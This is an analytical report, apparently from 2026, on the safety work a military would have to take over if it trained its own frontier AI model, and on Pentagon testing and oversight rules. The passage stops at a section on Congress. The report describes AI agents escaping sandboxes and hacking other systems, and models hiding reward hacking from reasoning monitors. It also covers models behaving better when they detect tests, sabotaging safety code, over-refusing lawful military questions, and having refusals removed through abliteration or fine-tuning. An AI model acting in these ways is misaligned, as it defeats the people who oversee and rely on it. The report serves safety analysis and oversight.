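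In September 2026 NASA and Boeing agreed to continue with Starliner, which will make another test flight without a crew, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight after astronauts got stuck* (2026). Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts will not fly in it until 2028 because of further safety redesigns. NASA also added crewed missions to its plans and will certify a new rocket to launch the capsule, according to Dodson's *NASA, Boeing Share Update on Commercial Starliner Development Plans* (2026). The space station is due to retire in 2030, so Starliner would have only about two years to carry crews there, but NASA still wants a second supplier.

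## What company safety teams do and what a military would lose

NASA struggled to judge Starliner partly because it had not obtained enough information from Boeing. A military that trained its own model would have all the available information about it, but it would also take over the safety work that AI companies now do. That work begins before training and continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

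### Eight jobs and what happens to each

A military that runs a company's model, or trains it further, keeps some of the results of the company's safety work, but one that trains a model from scratch inherits very little.

| Job | With a company's weights | With a model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Written behaviour rules | Already reflected in the model's habits | Free to copy, but need rewriting |
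| Alignment training | Comes with the weights, though further training can damage it | The military must rebuild it |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Results hold until the model changes | Testers are for hire, but secret subjects need government experts |
| Adversarial testing | Results hold for the model but not for new software around it | Fairly easy to hire |
| Study of internal workings | Possible, and easier if the company shares its tools | The military must fit tools to its own model |
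| Monitoring in use | Stays with the company | Software is for sale, but the military must build the team |
| System card | Describes only the version the company tested | The military must write its own |
| Access for outside testers | Does not extend to a closed network | Needs cleared testers and permission to look |

Developers start by writing down how the model should behave. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, and OpenAI calls it the Model Spec. Both companies let anyone reuse the text for free, so a military could copy it. Much of it would fit badly, because the companies wrote it for models that serve the general public. Anthropic says that some of its own specialised models do not fully fit its constitution. A military would have to settle questions that a company rarely faces, such as what the model should do when an order looks unlawful or when two officers give it conflicting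 instructions.

Alignment training teaches the model to follow the document. In one common method, a second model grades the first one's answers to thousands of sample requests against the written rules. The broad methods are public, but the companies keep the sample requests, the grading models and their knowledge of what failed private. A new team would need years of trial and error to replace that knowledge unless it could hire the people who have it.

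Dangerous-capability evaluations are easier to buy. To test for biological weapons risk, a company might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only the internet, then compare how far each gets with a planning task. For hacking, it has the model attack a practice network with known flaws. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation, with independent outside testing in all three. In the weapons tests, Google also considered whether the model had recognised it was being tested and deliberately done badly.

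A government has better experts than any company in some of these fields. Anthropic worked with the Energy Department's nuclear security agency in 2025 to build a filter for dangerous nuclear questions. But a military would interpret some of the test results differently. Its cyber command might have asked for a model with the hacking skills that a company would treat as a warning sign. The military would therefore need its own rules for how much capability is too much and who may use it.

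In adversarial testing, people and other models try to make the model break its rules. They may present a forbidden request as fiction, or hide instructions in a web page that the model will read. Specialist firms sell this testing, and many armed forces employ hackers who could learn to do it. The military would have to repeat the tests whenever it retrained the model or connected it to new software.

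Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings, usually to find out whether they match what the model writes. Anthropic, for example, has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. Anyone with the weights can attempt this work, but the tools generally have to be fitted to each model, and few people are good at building them.

Monitoring catches problems that testing missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes monitoring within the company that includes automated review of agents' past actions, programs that block suspicious actions, and checks on code changes. For outside users, companies screen requests and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A military that received only the model's weights would get none of this monitoring, and the Pentagon already had to monitor Claude Gov itself. A company also learns about new attacks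 from millions of customers, which a closed military network cannot match.

System cards and outside testers let other people check the rest. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company might start operating without permission. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, including company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis. A military could copy this arrangement using testers with security clearances, but only if it were willing to let them in.

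### How well the work performs

The evidence is fullest for Anthropic, partly because it publishes more about its failures than most developers do. Its August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. In the part on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from milder misalignment. Anthropic rates its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to help if a model were misaligned throughout and nobody knew.

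Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was light and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing.

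A low risk that depends on limited capabilities will not stay low as models improve. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models "very low". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low".

Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in its new models partly because of its experience with earlier ones. A military building its first model would also lack this experience, and it could learn little from Anthropic's record about a model trained on different data by different people.

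Experience has not prevented basic mistakes either. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its screening for chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed at the time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including a production run that trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour and a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. These are ordinary process failures, like the delayed safety fix before the Goldsboro crash.

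#### A penalty that hid the problem

Google's account of one training run shows how a sensible correction can make supervision worse. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to catch reward hacking, where a model gets a good grade by a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might rewrite the test so that its faulty program passes.

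In this run, a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, answer features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking vocabulary in the reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

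Suppose shortcuts also became 26% more common, rising from 100 to 126. Shortcuts the model didn't mention in its written reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, and those it did mention would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A supervisor who relied on the written reasoning would have reported a drop of about 10% when the total had risen by 26%.

The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact numbers may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Anthropic has also exposed its models' reasoning to grading, according to Mowshowitz. A military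 team new to the work could easily make the same mistake deliberately, because an inspector who finds a model writing about how to evade a rule will naturally want to train that out of it.

#### Looking inside

Researchers would like to check a model's internal activity directly, in case its written reasoning is misleading, and they have had some success. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, discusses one case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was in a safety test. When its researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition and reran the tests, the model behaved somewhat worse, so without this check they would have overestimated how well it behaved.

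But these tools cannot yet certify a model. Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain neural networks completely, which had proved difficult, and toward safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team was having more success translating internal activity into text, and Anthropic already ran monitors based on this, but the team did not consider such tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A military without them would lose less than it might expect from the companies' publications, although it would have no better tool to replace them.

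#### Filters and test environments

In November 2026, GAO investigators reported that they had obtained detailed, viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok despite the safeguards on all four (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). The results show that determined users can still get past the filters of four leading developers, which have spent years on the problem. They do not establish how much such a plan would add to what an attacker could find with a search engine.

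The 2026 escapes from test environments were more alarming. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters report that December. Developers normally run hacking tests in a sandbox, a group of computers cut off from everything else, so that the agent can attack only the practice target. If somebody leaves a connection open, the agent may reach and attack real systems.

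Anthropic wrote to Congress that the cases involving Claude were best understood as "a consequence of the misconfiguration" and did not show misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). A badly configured sandbox explains how an agent could reach an outside computer, but not why it failed to recognise that the computer was off limits. Ideally, a well-aligned agent would have stopped.

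Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that by August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures that it kept secret. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. She also warns that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

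A military would run hacking tests too, probably harder ones. A closed network would keep an escaped agent off the public internet but would not protect the other military systems on that network, some of which might be more important than anything the commercial agents reached.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Much of what a military would teach a model concerns deception, hacking and violence, and a well-known experiment gives some reason to worry about the side effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

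The researchers then asked the trained model open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. It praised tyrants, recommended crimes or said that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this emergent misalignment because the bad behaviour spread far beyond the subject of the training.

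The control experiments are more useful to a military than the headline figure. A model trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did a model trained on the same insecure code when the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it mattered that the assistant in the examples was harming a person who had trusted it.

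In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger word. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the trigger was present and almost never otherwise, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

#### Replications and limits

Other teams have reproduced the effect. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. They got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) used a setup closer to how companies train their models. The team taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained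 it on real Anthropic exercises in which cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in other settings. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

But the effect is uneven. Betley and colleagues' version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time on a wider set of questions, and an open model designed for coding did so about 5% of the time on the original eight questions. Training on 500 examples had much less effect than training on 6,000. The data was also artificially uniform, whereas a real training programme mixes many kinds of task. And a model can say that AI should rule the world without being able to bring that about.

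Developers can also treat emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely corrected a misaligned model. MacDiarmid and colleagues found a simpler precaution, which was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises. The model still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%.

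#### What it means for military training

This doesn't imply that learning how artillery works or how armies choose targets will make a model malicious. The security-class result suggests it won't, provided that the training examples make the legitimate purpose clear. A historical report about a deception operation is also different from an example in which the assistant deceives its user. No published experiment appears to have trained a model on realistic military data and measured its behavior on other tasks, so any estimate of the risk is a guess.

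Some military training would more closely resemble the experiments. A team might teach a model to write malicious code without any context, reward it for beating a simulated opponent in a game where it can cheat, or train it to comply with every request. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken safeguards.

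A military should therefore test a specialised model on subjects far from its training, using the phrases and file formats that its users would give it. Testers who asked a logistics model about logistics doctrine would struggle to detect that it had become less honest about maintenance records.

### Refusals of lawful questions

Militaries have a legitimate complaint that commercial safeguards can block reasonable questions from soldiers. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald and colleagues (2026) had veterans of the US Army and special forces write questions that a soldier might legitimately ask, then tested 31 public models and three military ones on them. The most restrictive model refused 98.2% of the questions outright. Models also gave vague or partial replies to up to 21.3% of the questions.

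The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells models to armed forces and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. Their questions also cover subjects that tend to trigger refusals, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a clerk drafting a travel order would be refused. The highest refusal rate came from one model, and others answered far more of the questions. Still, a medic or bomb-disposal technician who gets a refusal in the field may come to harm because of a safeguard meant to stop somebody else.

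The same work suggests that a military can fix this without training a frontier model. The team started with a small open model from OpenAI that it had already adapted for military use. It applied a technique called abliteration, which works roughly as follows:

1. Run the model on many requests that it refuses and many that it answers.
2. Compare the internal activity in the two cases and find the direction in which they differ most consistently.
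3. Alter the weights so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction.

Abliteration raised the share of questions the model answered by 66.5 percentage points and lowered its scores on other military tasks by an average of 2%. But it removes refusals indiscriminately, both to explain how a mine works and to help a user plan a war crime. Making a model that distinguishes between these requests means redoing some of the alignment training, with careful examples and graders who know the law of war. Whether a model's refusals should also restrain the government that uses it is a separate question about outside oversight.

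### The case for losing the company teams

Someone who favours an in-house model could fairly reply that the companies' safety work is flawed and shaped by the need to sell. Mowshowitz relays complaints about Anthropic from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, including that the company dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable, and that it wrote a second, weaker framework with no binding limits on its internal use of models. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic needed the flexibility and had accepted large commercial costs for safety, including strict biological filters and a delay in releasing Mythos, its model with advanced hacking skills. Both men have a point, but Anthropic decided for itself when its promises had become too burdensome to keep.

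Outside checks on the companies are also weaker than they sound. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few people, has close social ties to AI company staff and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed the ties, and it has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk was low but found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic declined to give British MPs the evidence it had redacted from METR's related study of the company's research. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, accepted in the reply that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

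A military would also need to do less to prevent misuse. Companies work hard to stop strangers from misusing their models, because anyone with a credit card can become a customer. A military knows who its users are and can discipline them, so it could drop many of the filters that annoy soldiers and give the staff who maintain those filters other work. It would still have to guard against insiders, as the NSA learned, and knowing its users would not prevent misalignment, bad training data or agents leaving their sandboxes.

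The argument that a military has less reason to hurry is weaker. A military has no quarterly sales target and can test a model for as long as it likes, but the Air Force still rushed Thor, and Hegseth has set a 30-day deadline for fielding new commercial models. A government that built a model because it feared falling behind China would feel similar pressure to use it early.

The main reassurance METR found in Anthropic's case was limited abilities, and that would at least apply to an in-house model well behind the frontier. The reassurance would hold only as long as commanders gave the model no more authority than a company gives its own agents, because a mediocre model with access to weapons or military networks could do more damage than a better one that writes software.

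## How a military would test its own model

Before giving an in-house model that kind of access, the Pentagon would put it through the checks it already uses for software and weapons, which US officials call test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In practice, TEVV is a series of approvals by different people. The Pentagon designed most of these approvals before large language models existed.

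Suppose a government laboratory has trained a frontier model, and the Navy wants to use it first to help planners at a headquarters on a secret network, and later to choose targets for an armed boat with no crew. The planning job would involve the first three steps in the table, and the targeting job would need all five.

| Step | Who decides | Main question | What can stop the model |
|---|---|---|---|
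| Security authorisation | An authorising official, usually from the organisation that will run the system | Could an enemy or an insider steal, alter or disable it? | The official refuses to let it onto the network |
| Developmental testing | The programme manager | Does it meet its written requirements? | It fails them, or nobody senior enough will accept a hazard |
| Operational testing | The Navy's test agency and, for large programmes, a separate Pentagon test office | Can ordinary sailors do the job with it against a realistic enemy? | The test office rejects the test plan, or a bad report persuades officials not to buy |
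| Legal review | Military lawyers | Could commanders use the weapon lawfully? | The lawyers find that they could not |
| Senior review | Three top officials, twice | Does the design leave people enough judgement over the use of force? | Any one of the three refuses |

### Security and hazard analysis

Security staff would first check who could log in to the headquarters model or copy its weights, whether the system keeps complete logs, and how quickly the Navy could restore it after an attack. Military hackers would try to break in. The authorising official would then weigh the remaining risk against the Navy's need, and could approve the model, approve it with conditions or refuse.

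These checks are much more likely to find an unlocked server than a hidden trigger in the weights. Security scanners look for known malicious code, and a model can behave badly without containing any. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a section of the 2026 defence act that orders broader security standards for AI, covering insiders, tampering and poisoned training data. The Pentagon must weigh these dangers against the drawbacks of slowing AI down. Basumallik and colleagues expect it to favour speed, because Hegseth wrote in January that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

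In developmental testing, engineers check the model against written requirements while they can still change it. For a radar, one requirement might be the distance at which it must detect a ship. A general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks, so the Navy would probably write requirements for a few approved uses, such as summarising an order without leaving out any unit, and forbid other uses until somebody had tested them.

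The engineers also carry out a hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for safety engineering. They start from possible accidents and work back to the causes. For the uncrewed boat, the analysis would go roughly like this:

1. The team lists the hazards. In one, the model mistakes a fishing boat for an enemy craft and attacks it.
2. It rates how bad each accident would be. Anything that could kill people counts as catastrophic, the highest of four grades.
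3. It rates how much control the software has. For a mechanical part the team would estimate how often it fails, but past failures are a poor guide to new software.
4. The two ratings determine how closely the team must check the software. If the software could kill people before anyone had time to step in, the team has to analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth.
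5. The team reduces the risk, preferably by changing the design so that the hazard disappears. Safety devices are the next choice, and warnings and training are the last.
6. A named official accepts whatever risk remains. If the risk is high, this has to be the service's top acquisition official.

The fourth step is a problem because engineers can't read a model's weights the way they read code. Under the standard, unfinished checks count as high risk. The Navy could ask the acquisition official to accept that risk, or it could give the model less control. For example, it could add a small, separate program that blocks the boat from firing outside a marked area. Engineers can check a program like that line by line.

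This method would probably be the military's most valuable contribution to AI safety. The blocking program works whether the model is confused, hacked or acting against its users, so the engineers don't have to find out which. The method helps less at the headquarters, because no simple program can block a plan that is subtly bad.

### Operational testing and a smaller test office

In operational testing, ordinary sailors use the system in realistic conditions while other people play the enemy. The testers might jam the network, feed the model false reports or run the exercise through the night so the staff are tired. They also have secret intelligence about what a particular opponent's decoys look like and what its hackers have tried. An AI company testing a model with volunteers cannot reproduce much of this.

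Each service has its own test agency, which is supposed to be independent of the people who developed the system. In 1983 Congress added a second check by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. For major programmes, the director must approve the test plan and report the results to the defence secretary and Congress. A major programme normally can't go into full production until those tests are finished and the director has reported, though the director cannot cancel a weapon.

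An in-house model might escape some of this. Congress barred contractors' employees from conducting operational tests of their employer's major systems. The ban would cover the staff of a contractor-run laboratory but not civil servants testing a model they had trained themselves. Hegseth has also made a faster purchasing route the default for software. Programmes on that route do not automatically count as major, however much they cost, so the director would have to choose to oversee the model.

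The director also has fewer staff for this work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 94 staff to 46: 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services' own agencies still run most of the tests, so the cut did not end operational testing. But the office oversaw more than 200 programmes before the cut, and with the same number now, each remaining employee would oversee more than four on average. Few of these employees are likely to be specialists in frontier models.

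### When the model goes into a weapon

Lawyers review every new or modified weapon before the military acquires it. They consider whether a treaty bans it, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether its users could direct it at military targets and away from civilians. They depend on the testers for facts about how the weapon behaves. If the boat's model misidentified one vessel in 50, the lawyers would have to judge whether a commander could still use the boat lawfully, perhaps only in waters without civilian traffic.

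The last step comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It permits such weapons if their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An officer who studies the area, knows what the boat will attack and decides to send it may have exercised enough judgement.

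Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military fields it, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the vice chairman must approve it. This second group must verify, among other things, that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, that operators can switch its functions off, and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. In an urgent case the deputy secretary can waive both reviews. Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to explain any waiver to Congress in writing within 30 days.

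Much of what a frontier model might do for a military falls outside this review. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or systems that are not weapons, so neither a hacking model nor the headquarters planner would need the review. The senior officials also don't review semi-autonomous weapons, in which the software finds and ranks targets but an operator chooses among them. The Navy could therefore skip the review by having an officer on shore confirm each of the boat's targets, even if the officer accepted nearly every suggestion. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the whole chain of software between detecting a target and striking it as a weapon in its own right, which would require a new Pentagon definition.

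The rules also fit poorly with how developers update models. A weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones, as a newly trained model's surely would. A laboratory that produced three models a year would need three reviews, or the Navy would have to keep an old model in service. For smaller changes, the directive has testers examine each new "operating state" and the ways the system moves between states. Testers can list these states for a missile, which might be searching, locked on or disarmed, but nobody can list them for a large language model.

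It is difficult to judge how strict the reviews are in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) says the department has shared little about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons.

### What NSPM-11 ordered and what has appeared

The White House's June 2026 memorandum NSPM-11 requires every AI system that national security agencies adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, and a robust one keeps working outside those conditions. Testers have measured both qualities in weapons for decades. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct a system. Steerability, the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" toward given objectives, is the closest of the four to alignment. The memorandum sets no measure or pass mark for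 any of the four qualities.

The Pentagon had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, and other officials had until the same day to plan an AI test range, if Congress provided the money. The NSA and the director of national intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) for White House review. As of early December, no new version of the directive appears to have come out, and there is no public sign of the test range or the methods. The methods may exist unpublished, since the memorandum allows agencies to classify them and calls for publication only "where appropriate".

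Specialists disagree about whether the memorandum makes testing stricter. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as discarding the Biden administration's layers of review before deployment. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) treats its testing clause as a new restraint on a government that had been removing restraints. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, and Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, see more continuity than change, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. Their reading seems the safest until the detailed rules appear. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, similarly writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that a standard's value is limited by the means of verifying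 it.

The missed deadline for the directive could be good or bad news. Shanahan thought 90 days was enough for modest changes but too short for an overhaul, and warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen". Senator Ruben Gallego also worried about haste, and asked Hegseth that June what he would do to limit the risks if the revision compressed testing (Gallego 2026). The delay may allow a more careful revision. Once the directive is issued, the Pentagon must review it every year, which it has never had to do before.

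Congress has set a slower schedule. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defence act requires a standard way of assessing the Pentagon's AI models by June 2027, and assessments of its major AI systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year, and systems still in research or testing don't count. An in-house model would therefore be exempt from the assessments during development. It could remain exempt if the Pentagon then gave it only to a few hundred hackers or planners, even though their work might be the most dangerous.

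### The NSA as examiner

The NSA would be the obvious agency to examine an in-house model, because it already has a central role in testing companies' models. Under a White House executive order from 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the NSA and other agencies maintain a secret benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to other trusted partners, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

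The order rules out compulsory licensing, and the White House excluded open-weight models from the programme. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House settled the details in early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems. Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "we want access to all the models" but did not say whether any company had handed one over through the programme.

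A company cannot refuse the label, even if it declines to share its model. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained in Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA assigns it using a benchmark developers can neither see nor contest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set the standard and apply it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) do the assessments, since they already hold clearances and take no money from AI developers.

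The NSA may be doing much more than the public programme suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported in December that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the voluntary programme has at times worked like a licensing system. VandeHei does not name the models or give the reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA found real dangers. VandeHei also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. That is an exaggeration, since the Energy Department has worked with Anthropic on nuclear questions, but it is probably close to the truth for hacking.

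The NSA would be in a more awkward position testing an in-house model, because it is part of the Pentagon and would be judging its own department's project, much as the Energy Department regulated its own weapons plants. Its benchmark also measures the wrong thing for a military that wants a model that is good at hacking, because the score doesn't show whether the model would use those skills only when told to.

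### Different questions

Military testers mostly want to know whether a system can do its job and whether an enemy can defeat it. Evaluators at AI companies and groups like METR ask those questions too, but they also ask whether the model itself would deceive its users, sabotage their work or behave differently when it appeared to be unmonitored.

To test the headquarters model, a military tester might plant a forged intelligence report and see whether the model bases its plan on it. A frontier evaluator might instead give the model a reason to sabotage the plan and an apparently unmonitored way to do it, then repeat the task with obvious signs of supervision and compare the results. A disloyal model would pass the forgery test if it were good at spotting forgeries, and the sabotage test would not show whether a loyal model is easy to fool.

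Directive 3000.09 shows how differently weapons testers think. It defines failure broadly and lists more than ten possible causes, including coding errors, jamming, decoys and enemy infiltration of suppliers, but not a system that works against its own users. The directive does require testers to analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which could include deception, but it does not describe how to do so.

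The Navy could add the evaluators' questions to its own tests, and the NSA's unpublished methods may already include some of them. But no published rule clearly requires this, and a programme manager who is short of time will do the required tests first.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the model fails with some fixed probability *p* each time somebody uses it, and that each use is independent of the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is:

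(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Testers who see no failures want to know how large *p* could still be. By convention they take the value at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives, for large *n*:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 60 trials without a failure, a generous number for a live exercise, testers can be 95% confident only that the model fails less than 5% of the time. After 3,000, they can be equally confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 trials. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the standard for nuclear weapons in accidents, they need about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if there is one failure. Even that rate might be too high for a busy system, because a model that received a million requests a day would fail about once a day.

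Unlike missiles, AI models are cheap to test many times. With 1,000 copies running at once, 3 million one-minute questions would take about two days. The same number of live exercises, at one a day, would take more than 8,000 years. The Navy could therefore run the required 3 million trials only if they were short and artificial.

Such trials are rarely independent. If the testers wrote 1,000 scenarios and had software produce 3,000 variations of each, they would have 3 million questions. But a model that handled one variation correctly might handle all the others in the same way, so in the worst case the testers would have only 1,000 independent results. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about one in 300. The calculation is even less useful against an enemy hacker, who will look for the rare input that causes a failure and send it repeatedly.

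A model that can recognise a test causes a more basic problem. The formula works only if the model fails as often in trials as in real use. That assumption is reasonable for a torpedo, which cannot tell a test range from a battle, but some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose the Navy's model recognises 99% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 1% are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. Three million clean trials then count as 30,000, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the trials set no limit at all, and running more of them does not help.

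The testers would not know which of these cases they were in. They could search the model's written reasoning or its internal activity for signs that it had recognised a test, but those methods can also miss such signs. Even without any plotting by the model, training that rewarded good behaviour mainly in test-like situations could make it behave better in tests than in use.

Regulators have had this problem with much simpler software. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by measuring the exhaust on ordinary drives.

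A military could do something similar, and here its realistic trials would give it an advantage over most companies. The Navy could run the model alongside its human planners for months, on real orders and networks, without acting on the answers. It could slip test cases into ordinary work and keep the dates secret even from the staff. These would be much harder for a model to recognise than a list of questions in a laboratory. But peacetime work includes few of the decisions that matter most in a war, and a model that can tell a test from real use may also be able to tell peace from war.

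## Who outside the military could check it

Nearly everyone who would run those tests works for the Pentagon or one of its contractors. Outsiders have some powers over what the Pentagon builds, most of them much older than language models. The table shows what each outsider could do about a secret frontier model that the US military had trained in-house.

| Check | What it could see | What it could compel |
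|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Budgets, secret briefings and subpoenaed documents | A change in the law or an end to the money |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most Pentagon records, including many secret ones | Some records, through a lawsuit |
| Pentagon inspector general | Most records and staff, unless the defence secretary objects | Documents from contractors |
| Courts | What the two sides in a case present | Anything the law requires |
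| Commerce Department testing centre | What the Pentagon chose to show it | Nothing |
| Whistleblowers | The daily work of the project | Nothing, but they can alert the others |
| Journalists | Leaks and public documents | Unclassified records, through a lawsuit |
| Allies | What Washington chose to share | Nothing, but they can withhold their own help |

### Congress and its auditors

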